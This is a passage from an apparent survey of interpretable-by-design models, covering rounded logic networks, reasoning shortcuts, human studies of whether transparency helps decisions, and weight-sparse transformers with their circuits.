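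### Rounding soft logic to hard logic

Another way to make the rules match the network is to turn the network into rules. Rule-based representation learners do this for ordinary tables. They convert each number into yes-or-no conditions such as "age over 65", combine the conditions in layers of "and" and "or" units, and add up the weights of the rules that hold. During training, an "and" unit gives each condition x a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies together the terms 1 − w(1 − x). If A is true and has a weight of 0.9, and B is false and has a weight of 0.1, the unit outputs 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. After training, the designers round the weights to 1 and 0, which leaves the rule "A" and an output of 1.

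Once the weights are rounded, the model is itself a set of logical rules, so the rules match it exactly and don't need to be extracted. But the rounded model differs from the one that training optimised, so it may be less accurate. The accuracy lost by rounding is called the discretisation gap.

The gap has received most attention in logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make image classifiers fast. A logic gate here takes two bits and outputs one, and there are 16 types, including "and" and "or". Each position in the network starts with a probability for each type of gate and outputs the average of the gates' outputs, weighted by those probabilities. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) explains that the usual method keeps only the most probable gate at each position after training.

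Suppose a position is 55% "and" and 45% "or", and its inputs are 1 and 0. "And" gives 0 and "or" gives 1, so the soft output is 0.45, but rounding the gate to "and" makes it 0. If a class's score is the sum of 100 such outputs, rounding drops it from 45 to 0. A class that scores 40 both before and after rounding would then win instead.

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report that training a logic gate network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, can take days to weeks and still leave almost half the network unused, which causes a discretisation gap (a loss of accuracy when the gate choices are rounded). During training, they add random noise to each position's preferences among gates and use only the output of the gate that then scores highest, while still computing the adjustments from the soft version. The network therefore trains with hard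 choices before the final rounding. This made training 4.5 times faster, reduced the gap by 98% and eliminated the unused gates. They attribute the improvement to the noise steering training towards solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, so rounding does less harm.

Other researchers have tried freezing layers one at a time, so that later layers can adapt to hard inputs. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, from September 2026, instead chooses when to fix each gate by predicting the effect on the final task, rather than by the gate's confidence. Closing the gap remains an active research problem, but it seems solvable.

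### How many rules a person could read

The programs that ∂ILP found have about three or four rules, which a reader can follow after working out what the invented relations mean. Neural LP gives far more rules on a knowledge graph because its formula for probabilities never gives exactly zero. On the graph with 237 relations, each of the 56,169 two-step chains has some weight for every relation it might predict. That makes more than 13 million weighted rules, which would take 154 days to read at one second each.

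A provably faithful set of rules can still be long. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that max-Neural-LP worked best with a threshold of about 0.00001, and the extracted rules need the same cut-off to be complete. The confidences for one relation add up to 1, so as many as 100,000 rules could lie just above that cut-off. The actual number may be far smaller, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. A reader can still find the few rules behind a single prediction, as with a deep decision tree.

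Each gate in a logic gate network is a very simple rule, and a rounded network meets the conditions of nativeness, agreement and coverage exactly. Its inputs are bits such as "this pixel is bright", but after a few layers, each gate combines two bits that nobody has named. Reading a circuit of a million gates at one second per gate would take more than 11 days. Designers value these circuits for their speed. A person could check any calculation in one but would learn little about why it classifies a photograph as a frog.

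### Correct rules about the wrong symbols

A network can also follow a correct rule whose symbols don't mean what their names suggest. Neuro-symbolic systems use a neural network to turn an image into symbols, such as digits, and then apply rules to those symbols to compute the answer. In a common test, the system must add two handwritten digits. People supply the rule for addition and the correct sums but don't label the individual digits, so the network has to learn to recognise them on its own.

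Suppose every training example pairs a 3 with a 5. The network can read both digits as 4, and the sum, 8, is always right. Given two 3s, the system then answers 8 instead of 6. It applies the correct rule correctly, but its symbol "4" stands for the wrong digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls such solutions reasoning shortcuts and describes them as unintended optima of the training objective. Further training on the same examples does not correct the misreading, because the sums are already right. Reasoning shortcuts are related to concept leakage, in which a variable has its named meaning but carries additional information.

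In 2017, Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP together with a layer that assigned images to numbers, to recognise when one number comes just before another. The system learned to interpret the image of each digit n as 9 − n, so a 6 became 3 and a 7 became 2. This reversed the order of the digits, so the system got the right answers by testing for "comes just after". Someone who read the rule without checking the digits would wrongly conclude that the system recognised when one number comes just after another. Evans and Grefenstette found this intriguing as an illustration that any symbol can stand for any concept.

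*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, warns that researchers and users are likely to assume that a concept means what its name suggests. Shortcuts do the most harm when people use the rules as explanations or apply the learned symbols to a new task, because accuracy on the original task does not reveal them.

More varied training examples can rule out some shortcuts. If the data also contain two 3s with the sum 6, the network can no longer read a 3 as 4. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the reversal of the digits, and proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete. This means no known method can check every task without the work growing explosively with the task's size. Ten digits can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways, not counting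 the ways to read two different digits as the same one.

Marconato and colleagues conclude that reasoning shortcuts are difficult to deal with and cast doubt on how interpretable existing systems are. Finding a shortcut in a trained system can be much easier than proving that none can exist. In the experiments in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), comparing the digits the network read with the true digits immediately revealed the shortcuts. That check requires digit labels, which these systems are trained without, and it doesn't work for symbols the network created during training, because they have no true labels.

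## Whether people understand these models better

An explanation can match a network exactly and still mislead its reader, as when someone takes a learned symbol "4" for the digit 4. Whether people understand a model is therefore a separate question, and only experiments with people can answer it. The usual case for readable models goes from transparency to understanding to safe use, and it needs every step of this argument:

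1. The person using the model can see how it computes its answers.
2. Someone who sees this can predict what the model will answer.
3. Someone who can predict the model's answers notices when one is wrong.
4. Someone who notices a wrong answer corrects it, and otherwise relies on the model.
5. So people decide better with a readable model than with a black box.

An architecture can guarantee only that the computation is there to see. The rest depends on people.

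### Measuring understanding

In a simulation task, people guess the model's output before they see it. If the model prices an apartment at $1.4 million and someone expected $1.2 million, the simulation error is $200,000. To find out whether people notice mistakes, researchers include cases that the model gets wrong and check whether people's own answers move away from the model's. If people can correct values inside the model, as they can in a concept bottleneck, researchers can also record which values they change.

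Studies need two numbers to measure reliance, because people can rely on a model in different ways and still be equally accurate. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers on which the person also decides wrongly, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers on which the person decides wrongly. Suppose a model is right on eight cases out of ten. Ann accepts every answer, so she is 80% accurate, with 100% over-reliance and 0% under-reliance. Bob corrects both mistakes but overrules two right answers, so he is also 80% accurate, with 0% over-reliance and 25% under-reliance.

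Someone who can predict a model's output won't necessarily notice when it is wrong. A person who knows that a model adds $350,000 for each bathroom can predict its prices by arithmetic, without asking whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom apartment. Doubting a price takes knowledge of apartments, so someone who can't see the model at all may still find the price absurd.

### Apartment prices in New York

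That model comes from the best-controlled test of the argument, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model with eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

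In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and gave their own price. People who saw the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions best, which supports the claim that seeing how a model works helps people predict what it will do. But people who saw the eight-input model's weights guessed worse than the average of the other groups, some of which saw no weights. Even eight inputs, few by machine-learning standards, were too many for seeing the weights to help people predict the model's output.

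The better guesses did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the transparent two-input model no more closely than the eight-input black box. Every group with a model priced these apartments more accurately than a group without one, but people would have done better still by accepting the model's price.

The last two apartments tested whether people notice the model's mistakes. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model priced them far too high. Seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its price for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who had not seen the weights. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

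In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could therefore compute the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first price and the model's prediction that the person closes. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple transparent model and the complex black box. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes either. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that pricing it beforehand had made them pay attention to it. To test this, they added a message about the unusual combination of rooms in the fourth experiment. People who saw the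 weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when there was one.

Transparency helped people predict the model but not notice its mistakes, and in three of the four experiments it made them worse at this. The experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants had no special expertise and decided case by case. The researchers, however, saw the large weight on bathrooms and could tell in advance which apartments the model would misprice. Transparency may be more useful to someone who examines a model before release than to someone who consults it many times a day.

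### Believing explanations of wrong answers

Image explanations are harder to test because nobody can simulate a convolutional network. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) instead tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, running 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Three of the four methods they tested are readable by design: the prototype network ProtoPNet, its tree-shaped counterpart ProtoTree, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The fourth, GradCAM, is a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network.

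In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species' names to keep people from relying on what they knew about birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

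| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Two networks designed to be readable, ProtoPNet and BagNet, did not consistently help people more than GradCAM, a heat map added to a model afterwards. People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With ProtoPNet and BagNet, they believed right predictions 18 to 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, versus 5 points with GradCAM. But GradCAM was clearly best when people had to choose among four species.

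Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. The correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and not significantly different from zero for ProtoPNet. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the network can score patches as similar when they don't look alike. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees does not explain ProtoTree's poor results. But when they had to point to the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's explanation, they did about as well as random guessing.

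*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the similarity values, which might help people judge the predictions, and that it asks people to give fine-grained numerical ratings to vague impressions, which is unreliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because people in their pilot studies struggled with the full versions. A complete ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision nodes, and participants decided only the last two steps.

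The participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to have, on average, 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9% higher accuracy for high-risk ones before they would choose it.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an explainable boosting machine, the tree-based additive model. The other five examined a boosted-tree model with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

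The researchers built common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the plot at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed it. One user of the additive model concluded that 38 was the best age for income: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

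The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, after registering their main comparisons. Users of the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately than users of SHAP and found the work less demanding. Some participants saw plots manipulated to show the least important inputs as the most important. Among them, users of the additive model had less confidence in the model than users of SHAP. This is evidence for the readable design, although the two groups also used different underlying models.

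But overall understanding was low. Across the two tools combined, only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain the score axis on plots of a single input, and nearly half did not understand it at all. About two thirds rated the model ready for use. People with more experience in machine learning read the plots better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

Researchers have also measured how hard the plots from additive models are to read. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) asked 83 people to rate the mental effort that different curves required. Such ratings can help designers draw better plots, but they don't show whether the plots help people make better decisions.

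### Correcting concepts in practice

Koh and colleagues tested corrections to concept bottlenecks by simulating an expert who is always right. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people make the corrections instead, with 12 clinicians diagnosing skin conditions and 104 lay people playing Blackjack. Participants' choices agreed more closely with the model's, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and their trust was sometimes misplaced. The study was small, and because all the clinicians could see and change the concepts, it could not show what the concepts added.

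*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 705 people. Some tasks were to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, using concepts such as "time pressure", and the others were to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received one of four kinds of help. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

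| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concepts than with no help. For readability, the relevant comparison is with people who saw only the model's answer, and the gains of 2 to 4 points over that group were not significant. Concepts did help on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw the concepts but could not change them got 68% right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

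On the sparrows, the gain came from images the model got right, where accuracy rose from 74% without help to 89% with changeable concepts. On the images the model got wrong, people with changeable concepts were 60% accurate. The published averages imply about 69% for people without help, but rounding makes this figure uncertain by about five points, and the difference was not significant. If the difference is real, the readable model still led people to make some of its mistakes.

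Participants mostly changed the right concepts. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. This comparison is weaker than the others because people who chose to use the feature may already have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out people who never changed a concept made no difference on the emails. In both tasks, people who had changed concepts were also less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Some loss of trust may be appropriate, since the model is wrong one time in five.

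The statistical evidence for concept bottlenecks and prototypes is also less secure than the evidence on linear and additive models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a favourable comparison after seeing the data. The main texts of the HIVE and concept-bottleneck studies mention no such registration. The advantage of 86% over 79% especially needs a preregistered replication, because its p-value of 0.049 is just under the usual limit of 0.05.

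It would also need more realistic conditions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists mostly studies of paid crowd workers. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to spare their participants effort, and Furby and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts, less than a third of the number in the usual bird model.

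## Transformers trained to have separable parts

Nobody can follow a whole language model, but if each behaviour depended on only a few components, a reader could study those and ignore the rest. This is difficult in an ordinary transformer because most components take part in many unrelated behaviours. Several research groups have therefore changed how they train transformers so that the components specialise.

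### Why one neuron has several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A network would be easiest to read if each neuron represented one feature, but some neurons respond to several. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such mixed neurons are especially common in language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

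A layer with two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the neurons hold (1, 0), and the later layer correctly measures 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer measures 0.5 for each of them instead of 1. This error, called interference, is rare when the features are rare. Two features that each occur in 1% of texts, independently of each other, occur together in only 0.01%.

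The network represents an extra feature with little penalty, but nobody can read its neurons one at a time. The first neuron is −0.5 whether B or C is present, and the second is 0 both when A is present and when no feature is.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found that the early layers of language models represent many features in superposition, while the middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to a single feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a set of units as the items found by sparse autoencoders, which rewrite hidden states using a long learned list. This weakens the case for training models specially to have separable parts, though a behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each of them also serves other functions.

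### Making neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition by changing the rule that each neuron applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's value by a share, computed with the same formula that turns attention scores into weights. Values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 become about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0, but values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 become 0.25 each. A feature keeps most of its strength if it occupies one neuron but loses most of it if it is spread over several, which favors giving features their own neurons during training.

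Used alone, the new rule made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's values to a standard size. Their models, with up to 50 billion parameters, then performed about as well as ordinary ones.

To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one explanation that fit at least 80% of the strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons they could explain rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five of the 60 neurons they examined, which could be chance.

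Part of the gain may also have come from hiding features elsewhere. The normalisation step enlarges values that the SoLU has shrunk, so a feature spread over many neurons can pass through the SoLU as small values and regain its strength afterwards. The evaluators would have missed such features because they looked only at neurons' strongest responses before normalisation. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence that features were hidden this way. They still considered SoLU a net benefit, but they later became more pessimistic about the measure because a neuron with one meaning when it responds strongly can have others when it responds weakly. In terms of the five conditions, the readable neurons may have been correctly named, but nobody knew their coverage.

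### Switching most neurons off

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward step with many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The survey by Yutong Gao and colleagues counts this as a readable design because the router's choice shows which parts of the model processed an input. It also presents specialised versions as part of a shift towards readable designs that scale. But knowing that expert 12 processed a token explains little unless expert 12 has a single function. According to *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), the units in mixture-of-experts models still have several meanings.

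Their own design instead limits how many individual neurons can be active. They trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward step and keeps only the eight highest values for each token, setting the rest to zero. A language model described what activates each of 100 neurons, then used only its description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from switching neurons off.

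Sparsity reduced accuracy only slightly in this setting. They estimated that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the loss constant. They also trained an ordinary, narrower layer to imitate a sparse one and found that each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues knew the sparse model's real units, so they could also check whether post-hoc methods find them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output and compared each real neuron's output direction with the closest direction the autoencoder learned. The average similarity was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which imitates the layer's whole computation instead of only its output, reached 0.709. Both methods recovered the units only partly, which supports building readable units in from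 the start, at least for models this small.

### Removing the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead fixed almost all of a transformer's weights at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. This limited how widely each neuron could spread a concept.

Training starts with a dense transformer, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their sign, and sets the others to zero. If it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The share of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The models also keep only about a quarter of the values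 at each point where components exchange information. Gao and colleagues trained most of the models on Python code written by other language models.

At a fixed total number of weights, keeping fewer of them nonzero made the models less capable but easier to read. Making the models wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and readability, because the same number of connections can then be spread over more neurons.

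### Finding and measuring a circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Gao and colleagues use very small components, which they call nodes. A node can be a neuron, a single number inside an attention step, or the point where a layer takes input from or adds to one coordinate of the hidden state (a "residual channel"). An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The smallest useful circuit, one neuron that takes input from one state coordinate and adds to another, has three nodes and two edges.

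They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, the model must close a string with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. In another, it must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` comes next.

A second training procedure finds a task's circuit by learning which nodes to keep. It replaces each removed node's value with its average over the training data (mean ablation), so the node no longer responds to the input. The procedure looks for the smallest set of nodes with a task loss of 0.15, roughly an 86% probability for the right answer. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues also tried removing only the circuit, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

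### Closing a string

The whole string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons and one attention head, a part of an attention step with its own weights. For each position, the head computes a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The better the query matches a key, the more of that position's value the head copies.

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
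2. At the end of the string, the attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal as the value.
3. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

If the second neuron's signal is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, then after `("hello` the head copies a 1 and the model closes with a double mark. When the opening mark is changed to a single one, the head copies −1 and the model closes with a single mark. The query at the end of the string is nearly constant, so a reader doesn't need to work out how the model computes it.

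The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But the parts may also serve other purposes through the other 32 edges, and only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

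### Counting brackets, and fooling the model

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all tokens so far, and writes the average to a state coordinate as a measure of nesting depth. A second attention head then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

Made-up numbers show the weakness. Let each opening bracket count as 1 and the threshold be 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05, and the model correctly closes it with one bracket. A nested list with two has an average of 0.1, so the model closes it with two. But averaging is a poor way to count, and it should fail in two situations:

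- If a code comment before the flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket and makes the text 25 tokens long, the average is 2/25 = 0.08. The model should close the flat list with two brackets.
- If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05. The model should close it with one.

Gao and colleagues tried both on the real model, and both caused errors. The second also worked on the complete, unpruned model and on dense models of similar capability. This is the paper's best evidence that a reader can understand such a circuit, because reading it led to correct predictions about inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit. The result is also unusually practical, since it exposed a mistake in models whose own circuits nobody had read.

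The evidence covers only three circuits, though. Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple, then interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The bracket circuit needed some manual simplification, and its main parts have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find without knowing the task. Gao and colleagues describe only a partly interpretable algorithm for the third circuit, which recalls a variable's type.

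### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A small circuit that solves a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

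Drori then gave the pruning procedure a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed roles after pruning, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

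A further test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The full model chose the right pronoun for the first person 89% of the time when the two people had different genders and 81% of the time when they had the same gender. Drori pruned it using only sentences with different genders, and many of the resulting circuits had learned to choose the opposite gender to the second person's. That rule works on those sentences but fails whenever the two people have the same gender, so the full model could not have been using it.

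These results concern the pruning method, and Drori says they don't count against weight-sparse training itself. Unlike OpenAI, he set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value (mean ablation), which gave smaller circuits. He suspects that mean ablation would give more faithful circuits but would need about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even mean ablation is not a full test. A stricter test would replace a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes in training, and they found this much harder to pass in early attempts.

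The sixteen-fold difference in size is weaker evidence of readability than the bracket prediction because it depends on the pruning procedure finding the model's real circuits. The same doubt applies to the small circuits in Korznikov and colleagues' model, which they found by setting all other neurons to zero. A commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, so that a circuit can't depend on removals whose effects happen to cancel out.

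### Reading one weight at a time

If pruning is unreliable, an alternative is to study each connection without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) did this for nonzero weights in the feed-forward steps in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`".

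To test a rule, they delete the weight, then restore it only where the rule applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, undoing 90% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0008, undoing 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text. The table shows how many weights passed on new text, first on one sample and then under a stricter test that combines ten.

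| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models did much better than the dense ones. The ranking was the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine incoming weights had separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

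Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly add that most parameters in the sparse models are explained if zeros are counted, since zeros need no explanation. But this reveals little about how the model works, because the nonzero weights do all the computing. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, without describing what it contributes. Most of them test a single word, and the method cannot express conditions such as "inside an open string", so it may miss weights that have a clear purpose. The method is best treated as a way to compare models.

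### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, both to train and to run, than dense models of comparable capability. Part of the reason is that an Nvidia H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, so the fast circuits would spend most of their time on zeros. Training also has to compute adjustments for all the weights, including the zeros, to decide which to keep.

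Better software could reduce the extra compute, but Gao and colleagues argue that such sparse networks can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips. They say it will be infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way, and needing a hundred times as much compute would put training the largest models out of reach. They hope instead to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger models. In a separate post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a new, readable model is a drawback the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

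The team also found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. Many nodes, especially in circuits for harder tasks, have more than one meaning, though less often than in dense models. Some carry information in their exact value, as the bracket average does, so a reader needs to know how strongly they respond as well as when. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions, and accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. When Leo Gao announced the work on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could reach circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

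### From sparse models back to dense ones

Sparse models could still help to explain dense ones, even if nobody will train a frontier model sparsely. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before each attention and feed-forward step. Each bridge can convert the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's and back. Part of the training runs the first layers in one model and the remaining layers in the other, and the loss is lower when the final predictions match the dense model's. The two models therefore have to compute similar things at the same depth.

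The team then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They gave both models code with a double-quoted string, found the sparse model's state coordinate for the type of quotation mark and changed it to the value for a single mark. The bridge translated this into a change to the dense model's state, and the dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A second edit made the model process code ending in `return True` as if it ended in `while True`, which should be followed by a colon. This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

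Both edits changed the dense model's behaviour in the predicted direction, so the coordinates correspond to something the dense model uses. But the evidence is limited to two hand-picked examples in four-layer models, and the second edit worked only partly. The sparse model is also a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so it is only as faithful as the bridges are accurate.

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues proposed a method that needs no second model in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. This splits one dense step into many small units. For example, a unit might double the first input, then add the result to the first output and three times the result to the fifth. Researchers can remove each unit separately to see the effect.

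They fit the two matrices using less than 1% of the data needed to train competing replacements, including transcoders, and one variant uses no data. When their replacements and the competing ones had nearly the same loss, their circuits reached the same targets with fewer edges on GPT-2, on three versions of Qwen2.5 and on Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model than any of OpenAI's sparse ones. In the larger models, however, they replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices only in the smallest GPT-2, where they had to retrain the nonzero values to make up for the accumulated errors.

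This makes it much easier to find a small set of connections, but not to name the parts they connect. Each unit in Yan and colleagues' method still takes its inputs from the dense model's own neurons and state coordinates, where superposition remains. In the example, a reader would know that the unit passes on twice the first input, but might not know what that input means.

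## Named concepts inside a large language model

Sparse training makes a transformer's parts easier to separate, but a person still has to work out what each part means. Other researchers instead have a language model compute each word's score as a sum of variables that a reader can inspect or that people have named in advance.

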